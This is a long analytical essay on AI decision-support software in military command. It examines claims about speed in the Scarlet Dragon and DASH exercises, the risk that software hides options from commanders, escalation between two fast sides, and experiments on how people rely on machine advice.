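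In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the Army War College, predict that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Officially, a person would still control each decision. The title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt start hiding them as the belt speeds up. Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping people in charge of each use of force will almost certainly fail in high-intensity war, and that machines able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable.

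Hill and Gerras give a persuasive account of overload, but their conclusion also assumes that nobody can slow the belt. In the episode, the supervisor controls its speed and orders it faster because she sees no unwrapped chocolates. A headquarters whose own software produces 5,000 proposals a day can likewise control the rate, and could ask for fewer. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles can't, because the enemy sets the pace. Hill and Gerras argue that delay does harm at the headquarters too, since each late decision makes the next one more out of date. That harm should be considered when deciding whether to slow down, but for many targets it will be small.

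### Deception and orientation

Critics of network-centric warfare have long objected that more information doesn't remove uncertainty, least of all when the enemy supplies some of it. Missile defence is again an example. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) considers the 20 to 30 minutes that a warhead from North Korea would spend coasting through space, which is long enough for more than one attempt at interception. But in a near-vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can make the balloon look like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors, or put the warhead inside a balloon. Defenders with plenty of time and data may therefore still not know what to shoot at. Some proposed systems would use long observation to tell the objects apart, so the extra minutes have some value, but the attacker can keep improving the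 decoys too.

*The Triage Trap* (Eli Talbert, 2026) cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side struck decoy artillery while the real threats moved freely, and lost about half its force. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, admits that few details are available. The mechanism is plausible, though, and faster targeting could make the problem worse, since a force that strikes decoys faster runs out of ammunition sooner. White adds that an enemy who learns what triggers an automated response can provoke it on purpose.

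Supporters of speed have two replies. First, Owens claimed only that a force should be less confused than its enemy, and a force that mistakes some decoys for real weapons may still meet that standard. Second, a fast force can correct its mistakes sooner. If another drone pass shows within ten minutes that the destroyed gun was a wooden decoy, the next strike can go elsewhere. Correction does much less good if the first strike hit a clinic by mistake.

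Boyd had doubts about the technological version of his idea. By 1987 American forces had suffered several command failures, including the botched attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. Boyd summarised the official response as more sensors, more computers, more displays and more fusion centres, tied into "one giant, fully informed, fully capable C&C system". He thought this relied on hardware where human understanding was needed. He made this argument a decade before Cebrowski and Garstka's article, and it remains one of the better criticisms of network-centric warfare.

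Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the observe-orient-decide-act loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. It draws on their culture, training and experience. If a staff wrongly believes that the enemy will attack in the north, it will notice movement there, read it as preparation and send its drones there. Working ten times faster would only lead the staff to the same mistake sooner. Boyd warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and ultimately chaos. By harmony he meant the mutual understanding that people build through shared experience.

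One of his examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish had the usual reports and a radio network linking him to his three divisional commanders. He also spent most of his time with his units or flying between them, and had staff officers follow two of the divisions and report to him separately. He once listened in to subordinate units' radios and corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. The network helped him do this, but he also had independent sources and enough experience to recognise that something was wrong.

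In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, James Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to argue that AI makes human involvement more important. Boyd also valued speed, and warned that harmony without rapidity makes a force rigid and predictable. Software could help with orientation, but it would be a different product from one that ranks weapons by time to strike. It could, for instance, show a staff how often its past warnings of an attack in the north were not followed by one.

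### Options the commander never sees

Talbert's main concern is what he calls the triage trap. Software that sorts many possibilities has to leave most of them out, and a commander can't choose an option that never reaches the screen. Suppose a program considers forty buildings and displays the one it scores highest. It may have scored another building almost as high, or the evidence may have fitted a clinic nearly as well as a headquarters. The commander sees only the displayed building and can approve it or not.

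Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees the alternatives but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the officer never sees the alternatives, so telling the officer to be more sceptical does little good. The review calculation has the same gap, because its 80% catch rate applies only to the proposals that reviewers see. If the program wrongly discards the real headquarters, or never offers the option of waiting, reviewers cannot catch the error.

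Staffs have always filtered reports for commanders, and Riera, the battalion commander in the Army exercise, didn't want to see every one. A tired captain who drops a report from the morning briefing also removes an option without anyone noticing. Talbert accepts that the pressures behind the trap are old, and he blames institutions more than software. But software changes the scale of these omissions and the chance of discovering them. One program may filter for every headquarters in a theatre, so the same omission occurs in all of them, whereas fifty captains would drop different reports. A commander can also ask a captain what he left out, but can see what software left out only if its designers have kept the rejected options and given people a way to view them.

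Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations, alternative targets or uncertainty, even when this takes longer. He doesn't show how often the trap occurs, which would be hard to count because nothing the commander saw would reveal it.

### Two fast sides

All these arguments are about one side's speed, but an enemy can buy computers too. If both sides cut their cycles from 60 minutes to 24, neither gains on the other, and each has 36 fewer minutes in which to notice a mistake. Each side still has a reason to make the cut, because staying at 60 minutes against an enemy at 24 would be worse.

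White describes a possible end point, a "predict-act" system in which commanders set a confidence threshold in advance and the machine acts once a prediction passes it. Some close-in ship defences already work roughly like this. If two nuclear-armed states relied on such systems, a faulty sensor could trigger a pre-emptive move by one, which would trigger the other's response before any leader knew that a crisis had begun. White cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

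The analogy is weaker for decision support than for automated weapons, because the trading programs could buy and sell without human approval. A system that only recommends can't start a war by itself, although an officer who approves everything in seconds provides little more protection than no officer. The analogy also understates how hard it would be to stop an escalation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that markets responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices swing too far, and it suggests something similar for military AI. But no one has the authority over two hostile states that an exchange has over its traders, so each state would have to trust the other to stop.

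Horowitz identifies a slower route to the same danger, which needs no automatic firing. If leaders fear losing a conventional war within hours, they may adopt riskier nuclear arrangements in advance. They might plan to launch on warning, before any enemy weapon has landed, or give local commanders the authority to launch. He also sets out the case against alarm. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and countries confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have little reason to gamble on unreliable automation. Countries without that confidence, he suggests, will find it more tempting. He is candid that there is hardly any evidence yet to settle the question. (How language models behave in simulated crises is a separate matter, because it concerns the choices they make and not their speed.)

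The two sides of this debate are partly talking about different uses of the time that faster assessment saves. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. Software that detected launches sooner would have given an officer in his position longer to think, but a command system that expected an answer sooner would have given him less time. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes the aim well, asking that warning not come faster than understanding.

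### Which decisions have to be fast

A decision has to be fast when the enemy or physics sets the deadline and missing it costs more than a mistake would. A standard formula from decision theory makes the second condition precise. Let *F* be the cost of acting when the threat isn't real, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is. If there is no time to learn more, acting is the better choice when the probability that the threat is real exceeds

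*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a ship's radar shows what may be an incoming missile, far from any civilian traffic. Losing the ship would be 99 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, so *M* is 99 and *F* is 1. The crew should fire if the chance of a missile is above 1%, and they could leave that decision to a machine. If the object could be an airliner, *F* might also be 99, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Now suppose a building may be a headquarters or a clinic, and wrongly striking a clinic would be 19 times as bad as failing to strike a headquarters. The staff should then be at least 95% sure it is a headquarters before striking. These ratios are invented, and no formula can supply the moral judgement needed to put a number on a clinic, but they show why a single confidence setting can't suit every decision. White similarly recommends near-certainty in a murky crisis and accepts less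 certainty in fast defensive fighting. Talbert would let missile defence and the interception of drone swarms run at machine speed, but keep deliberate strikes slow.

Unlike with the missile, the staff can also usually learn more about the building by waiting. Its occupants might leave tomorrow, but the building will still be there, and another day of watching may show ambulances at the door. A four-minute assessment is still useful, but the staff gain very little by making the decision that quickly.

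The harder cases have a real deadline, and errors in them have serious consequences. In a nuclear alert, the most extreme case, it makes sense to speed up detecting and checking the launch and leave the remaining time to the people deciding. For the launcher on the road, a second drone may help more than faster software. As long as the drone keeps the launcher in view, the search area stops growing and the staff can take its full hour.

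## Speed and quality measured in military exercises

An armed force can test whether software helps its staff by having people do the same job with and without it. The US military has run versions of this test since 2020 and has published some of the results, mostly on speed. Several officers who took part have been fairly open about what went wrong.

### Scarlet Dragon

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, started the Scarlet Dragon exercises around a table in 2020. The U.S. Department of War says they now take place three times a year and include other services and companies. Soldiers search for possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Each cycle starts with simple simulations and ends with live rounds fired at practice targets. *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with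 Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*, in Army Times, describes an early run in which the force scanned 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and finished by dropping two bombs on a range.

The corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through these exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains.

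Probasco doesn't say what "matched" means. It could refer to targets handled per day, minutes from detection to strike, or the share of strikes that hit the intended target. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting, so the comparison was probably about output or speed. Probasco also doesn't say who judged the comparison. She was studying how the Army built and bought the software, and she considered it inappropriate to publish details of a system in use. She relied on unattributed interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one development exercise in June 2023.

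The two headcounts may not cover the same work. The 20 people worked in the newer targeting cell, while the 2,000 were staff who supported the 2003 cell. The newer cell had outside help, including at least 21 software companies (interviewees put the number as high as 70), and was firing at practice targets rather than fighting a war, as the 2003 cell had been. The hundredfold ratio therefore deserves much less confidence than the claim that Maven saves a lot of labour. That claim is easy to believe, because without Maven soldiers collect data, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand.

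Army leaders now want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The corps' actual output has been far lower. It told auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that its targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation. It also said that more advanced AI might raise this to 5,000 a day, a hoped-for rate about ninety times as high (GAO, *Defense Command and Control*, 2025).

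The best evidence on quality from Scarlet Dragon is anecdotal. Soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. People with calibrated trust should respond this way, but Probasco could not count the times when nobody noticed a problem. Vendors' engineers also worked alongside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. A unit without an engineer on site might take longer to spot a problem and much longer to get it fixed.

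### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments are more informative because most of them have a comparison group. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the first three experiments focused on one. Programmers get two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, work through simulated problems first without the tool and then with it.

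| Run | Decision | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about an object: attack, rescue, resupply | Seven times faster with software | No more errors than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | Under 10 seconds, against 10 to 16 minutes for people | On a par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action | Under 1 minute, against 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
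| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure released |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions against a target, then courses of action | No figure released | No figure released |

DASH 1, the smallest of the DASH sprints, involved four companies and a team of military programmers. *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2025) reports that US and Canadian battle managers tried the tools. The Air Force told Breaking Defense that AI sped up battle staff decision-making sevenfold in an experiment (*AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*). Later figures were much larger.

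In DASH 2, six companies and a military team had to match an identified target with the best available weapon and any support it needed, such as a second aircraft or a data link. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), their tools answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone.

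Estimates of how much faster the software was vary widely. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said it was sixteen times faster. An airman who took part remembered the unaided job taking about ten minutes. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, which means the software finished 120 times sooner. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that it was 400 times faster per plan. All of these figures could be right, because they may time different things. Ohlund's is the most useful to a commander if it includes the time a person needs to read the options and choose one, but the Air Force hasn't explained how it was calculated.

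Claude also said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". They contained subtle errors, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and spotting these takes someone who knows the sensors. He blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better, though he wanted people to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this partly as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

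None of this contradicts the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, since people write bad plans too. But the official account omits the people's error rate, so both could have done well or both badly. Its only percentage is for a single tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. One fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and at 70% validity about 90 of them would be invalid. A battle manager can't read 300 plans in three minutes, so the software ranks them and the manager looks at the top few. The most important measure is how often those few are valid, and the Air Force hasn't released that number.

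### When the software beat the people

The most impressive result came from DASH 3, in which operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write full courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange radio signal, or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that people typically took 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

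The 97% is the score of the best of seven teams, and the Air Force published no average. Selecting the top score after the fact somewhat overstates how accurate that team's tool is. If seven tools were each right 85% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% by chance alone. This effect is too small to explain the gap of 49 points.

The conditions of the experiment may help explain the people's low score. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but had to plan for space, cyber and naval forces too. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified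 approximations of the data they normally work with. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure.

The company with the best tool had cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% therefore partly reflects work that people did before timing began. A fairer comparison would have given the battle managers the same prepared material or counted the company's preparation time.

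DASH 3 is still good evidence that, when someone has prepared the data, software can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems, which are common in war. It is much weaker evidence that software can beat an experienced crew at its usual job. It also doesn't settle whether the tools had overcome the trouble with weather that Claude described, because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather and organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and found it a good place to start.

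Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He pointed out that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step had an independent 3% chance of error and nobody caught the errors, only about 67% of plans would have none.

In May 2026 the Air Force began linking steps in a larger event called MASH (the M stands for "Multi-Decision"), where tools from different companies passed their results along a chain covering the three decisions from the earlier runs. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also practised during that week, while developers sitting behind the operators adapted the tools to their comments. A second team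 practising for a week without the software would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was continuing, and reported only "initial trends" towards faster decisions.

In July 2026 the Air Force again compared baseline runs with runs using companies' tools, and tracked both in real time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the set-up in some detail but gives no results for speed or quality.

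### What a scenario leaves out

The Air Force writes the DASH scenarios and judges the plans. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, which is better than having the vendors collect it. But the public results don't include the criteria for a valid plan, the number of plans scored, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

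Whoever writes the scenario also decides what the enemy does. An officer described the fight in DASH 2 as "generic red versus blue". Companies tested their tools in repeated 45-minute simulations of it and improved them after each one, so the tools may have become tuned to that scenario. A real enemy would try to find what the software misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce. Tools that scored well in the Las Vegas exercise could therefore do much worse in a real war, such as one over the Taiwan Strait.

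Scripted problems also come with answers. In the weapon-matching task, the battle managers began with an already identified target. The judges were grading the choice of weapon, so a sound plan for bombing a building could score as valid even if the building were really a clinic. Ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which Ohlund says future experiments will use, would be more realistic but harder to score.

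The published measures include almost nothing about harm to civilians. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among a battle manager's considerations when choosing a weapon, so judges may have marked down plans that ignored it. No official figure from Scarlet Dragon or DASH shows how often a staff proposed striking something it shouldn't have. Bombing ranges have no civilian sites, such as clinics, unless organizers add them. In a simulation, organizers could easily add realistic numbers of ambulances, buses and occupied houses, and report how many end up on the target list.

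The Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments use live data on operational networks, so they at least avoid the problem of clean data. GAO reports that twelve had taken place by the time of its audit, roughly one every three months. US Central Command told GAO that tools from one experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours, but it gave neither the starting number nor the share of targets that turned out to be correct. The experimenters also linked operational planning with logistics data, a less dramatic but perhaps more valuable result. Planners can now see at once whether a course of action would run short of supplies, whereas staff previously had to combine the information from separate documents and slides. The link helps commanders discard bad plans, while most of the other published gains are in producing more plans or targets.

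The headline figures from DASH are also limited because they mostly describe what the software recommended, while a commander needs to know what people decided after seeing the recommendations. DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, but the results the Air Force published are about the machines' speed, volume and accuracy. A crew using a tool that is right 97% of the time could be right more often than the tool by catching its mistakes, or less often by overruling it when it was right.

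### Keeping track of the results

GAO audited joint all-domain command and control from December 2022 to April 2025, with interviews at all 11 combatant commands. Besides the missing framework and duplicated work, it found that experimenters often gathered lessons but didn't share them widely. Several commands couldn't explain how their projects contributed to the joint effort. Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps said that other units would struggle to repeat their results because nobody had formally written down how to run such experiments.

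Some of the successes GAO cites were measured loosely. The corps reported 62 software updates in ten months and a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency", and GAO's audit repeats these figures without defining efficiency.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for measuring progress, share its lessons, and deal with obstacles such as overly strict classification. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, saying that an existing process for managing its investments would serve that purpose once it matured. In February 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

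Funding and organisation have changed more. The March 2026 memo that made Maven a lasting part of the budget also asked for options to put it under a new joint command-and-control office. CSIS reports that the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network, while the Pentagon had asked for $1.4 billion for the whole joint effort in 2025. The Air Force now owns the software that connects different companies' tools in its experiments, which should ease a worry officials raised with GAO about depending on one vendor. Sharing with allies remains difficult. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, from September 2026, found that the main obstacles were still political or bureaucratic, although NATO's version of Maven received full security approval within a year.

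The monthly reports required by the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy are also about speed. They would show an improvement if a staff approved targets in half the time, even if it approved twice as many bad ones.

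## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The Air Force has published how quickly its experimental tools write plans, but not what battle managers decided after reading them. Psychologists began measuring such decisions in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, because computers were taking over instrument monitoring. Their basic method, which has hardly changed, is to give people a task and a machine that helps with it, make the machine fail at planned moments, and count how often people notice.

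### Eighty students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group the aid was imperfect, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

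The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Nine of 39 students followed all six, and one followed none.

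On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94% of the time both in announcing events and in its instructions, but they put each figure at about 81%. Still, those who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Attention probably mattered too, since the joystick needed constant correction and checking a gauge meant looking away from the target.

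Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, handling 89% of events correctly, against 84% for those without it. By a rough calculation from Skitka's averages, aided students handled about 94% of events correctly when the aid was right and 47% when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have to be wrong on about 22% of events before it stopped helping, and it was wrong on 12%. (People might rely less on a worse aid, which would raise the break-even point.) The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, which is much less reasonable for a list of buildings to bomb than for gauges in a simulator.

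Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to computerised displays on airline-style cockpit failures. Making some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it may mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check things. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. An officer's sincere account of having checked a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

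### Choosing a missile

The US Navy faced a similar design problem with a new Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and if a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend one.

Sixty-four engineering students received a paper mock-up of the display, a grid that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. Each student chose a missile once using the plain grid and once using a grid with circles that ranked the three candidates. For half of the students, a piece of intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

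The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students with a wrong ranking chose the right missile less often than students with a correct one. The experiment was small, with one decision per student in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The ranking was also wrong half the time, an error rate no navy would knowingly accept. Cummings and Guerlain cite a stronger test by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who studied how pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

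For their prototype, Cummings and Guerlain let the software find every missile that could reach the target but removed the ranking. A computer can quickly check fuel, distance and warhead to find the candidates, but choosing between them may depend on information it doesn't have, such as a warning that another target will soon appear. Maven does rank the weapons, at least in its public demonstrations.

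### How reliance changes with knowledge of AI

These early experiments used small groups, almost all of them American. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

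Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

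The main measure was how often people switched their answer. The table shows the estimated chance of switching after AI advice for people with the least background in AI, those with the most, and those at the level in between where switching was most likely.

| Measure of AI background | Least | Peak | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (news, friends, work) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
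| Experience (programming, using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the overconfidence of beginners, often called the Dunning-Kruger effect. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot are more selective. The peak falls near the average person in the sample, so a brief introduction to AI could make a recruit more inclined to follow its advice.

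The curve alone doesn't prove this explanation, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of advice. There were also few real experts, as only 25 of about 9,000 people got both quiz questions fully right. A smaller result, from people who had done badly in practice, is more convincing. The share of their answer changes that were improvements rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge apparently helped them choose which advice to follow.

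People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This is sensible, since someone who can't identify the aircraft is less likely to give up a correct answer by switching.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

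| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they leave out the trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had wrong advice. The cadets made 20 errors, which is 7.8% of 258, and the same calculation for civilians gives 18.0%. The published rates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Given chance variation, the rate could plausibly be between 4.4% and 12.1% for cadets and between 15.0%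 and 21.3% for civilians. The higher figures are the ones that estimate how often officers like these will follow an AI when it is wrong.

The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted a person as following advice only if they switched to match it. But their count of 516 is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce, so it seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the timed rounds, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 59 times, and they accepted it about 29 times, or roughly half. If the time limit made their first answers worse, they accepted a smaller share. This estimate is crude, but it makes the published comparison hard to rely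 on, in which algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias.

The difference between the groups in following wrong advice is better established, although its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI education helps. Cadets scored higher on AI background, at 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. In the statistical model, however, whether someone was a cadet predicted errors, but AI background and attitudes to AI did not. The cause could therefore be military training, the academy's selection of students, or cadets taking the exercise more seriously. Civilians also got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two answers. The model adjusts for practice scores, but this can't fully correct for comparing people who could do the task with people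 who mostly couldn't.

The civilians also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots spread in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying these aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, which is true. They also argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little, but that is harder to accept. The cadets were volunteers, about 45% of those invited, and earned a tiny amount of course credit. The task typically took 12 minutes, and no lives depended on it. Because everyone had to answer before seeing any advice, the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, such as those Skitka's students made when the aid failed to announce something.

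### Soldiers who trust the machine less

The largest of these experiments with military participants found aversion to machine advice instead of bias toward it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on it in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes legal scholars for often assuming without evidence that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, but he cautions that *Black Box Warfare* is a single study with clear limits.

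His complaint is fair, but the experiment compares soldiers' trust in software with their trust in officers, and doesn't measure whether they rely on software too much. A participant who approved every bad strike that an officer proposed and 80% of the bad strikes that the software proposed would appear averse to the algorithm despite approving most of its mistakes. The result still weakens the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine.

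A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprinted the study's abstract, asked whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They may well have been more careful than a tired officer on a night shift. Another reader, citing the paper's tables, noted that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Some of the variation in approvals therefore comes from differences between the people reviewing the advice.

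Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that machine advice made no detectable difference in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each and told them to imagine they were covering a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled gun. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone or camera. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their rules required positive identification of hostile intent.

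Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted what they saw enough to ignore the software. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the researchers don't claim that such labels would make no difference in battle.

The Australian result is consistent with Skitka's if we account for attention. The cadets only had to watch the stranger, and they could see on the screen what he was carrying. Skitka's students had equally good evidence on their screens, but had to interrupt another task to look at it. Staff reviewing a list of targets may be worse off than either group, because they can't see inside a building, and the evidence that it is a clinic may be in a record nobody has opened.

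### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets will operate or supervise these systems for years before they can decide whether to buy them, so the views of senior officers matter more for those decisions. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment. In this method, researchers show people descriptions of imaginary systems with randomly varied features, then work out from their answers how much each feature matters. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko varied nine features, covering what the system was used for, what happened as a result, and who oversaw it.

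Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports that officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it, and when there was international oversight. The officers also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power.

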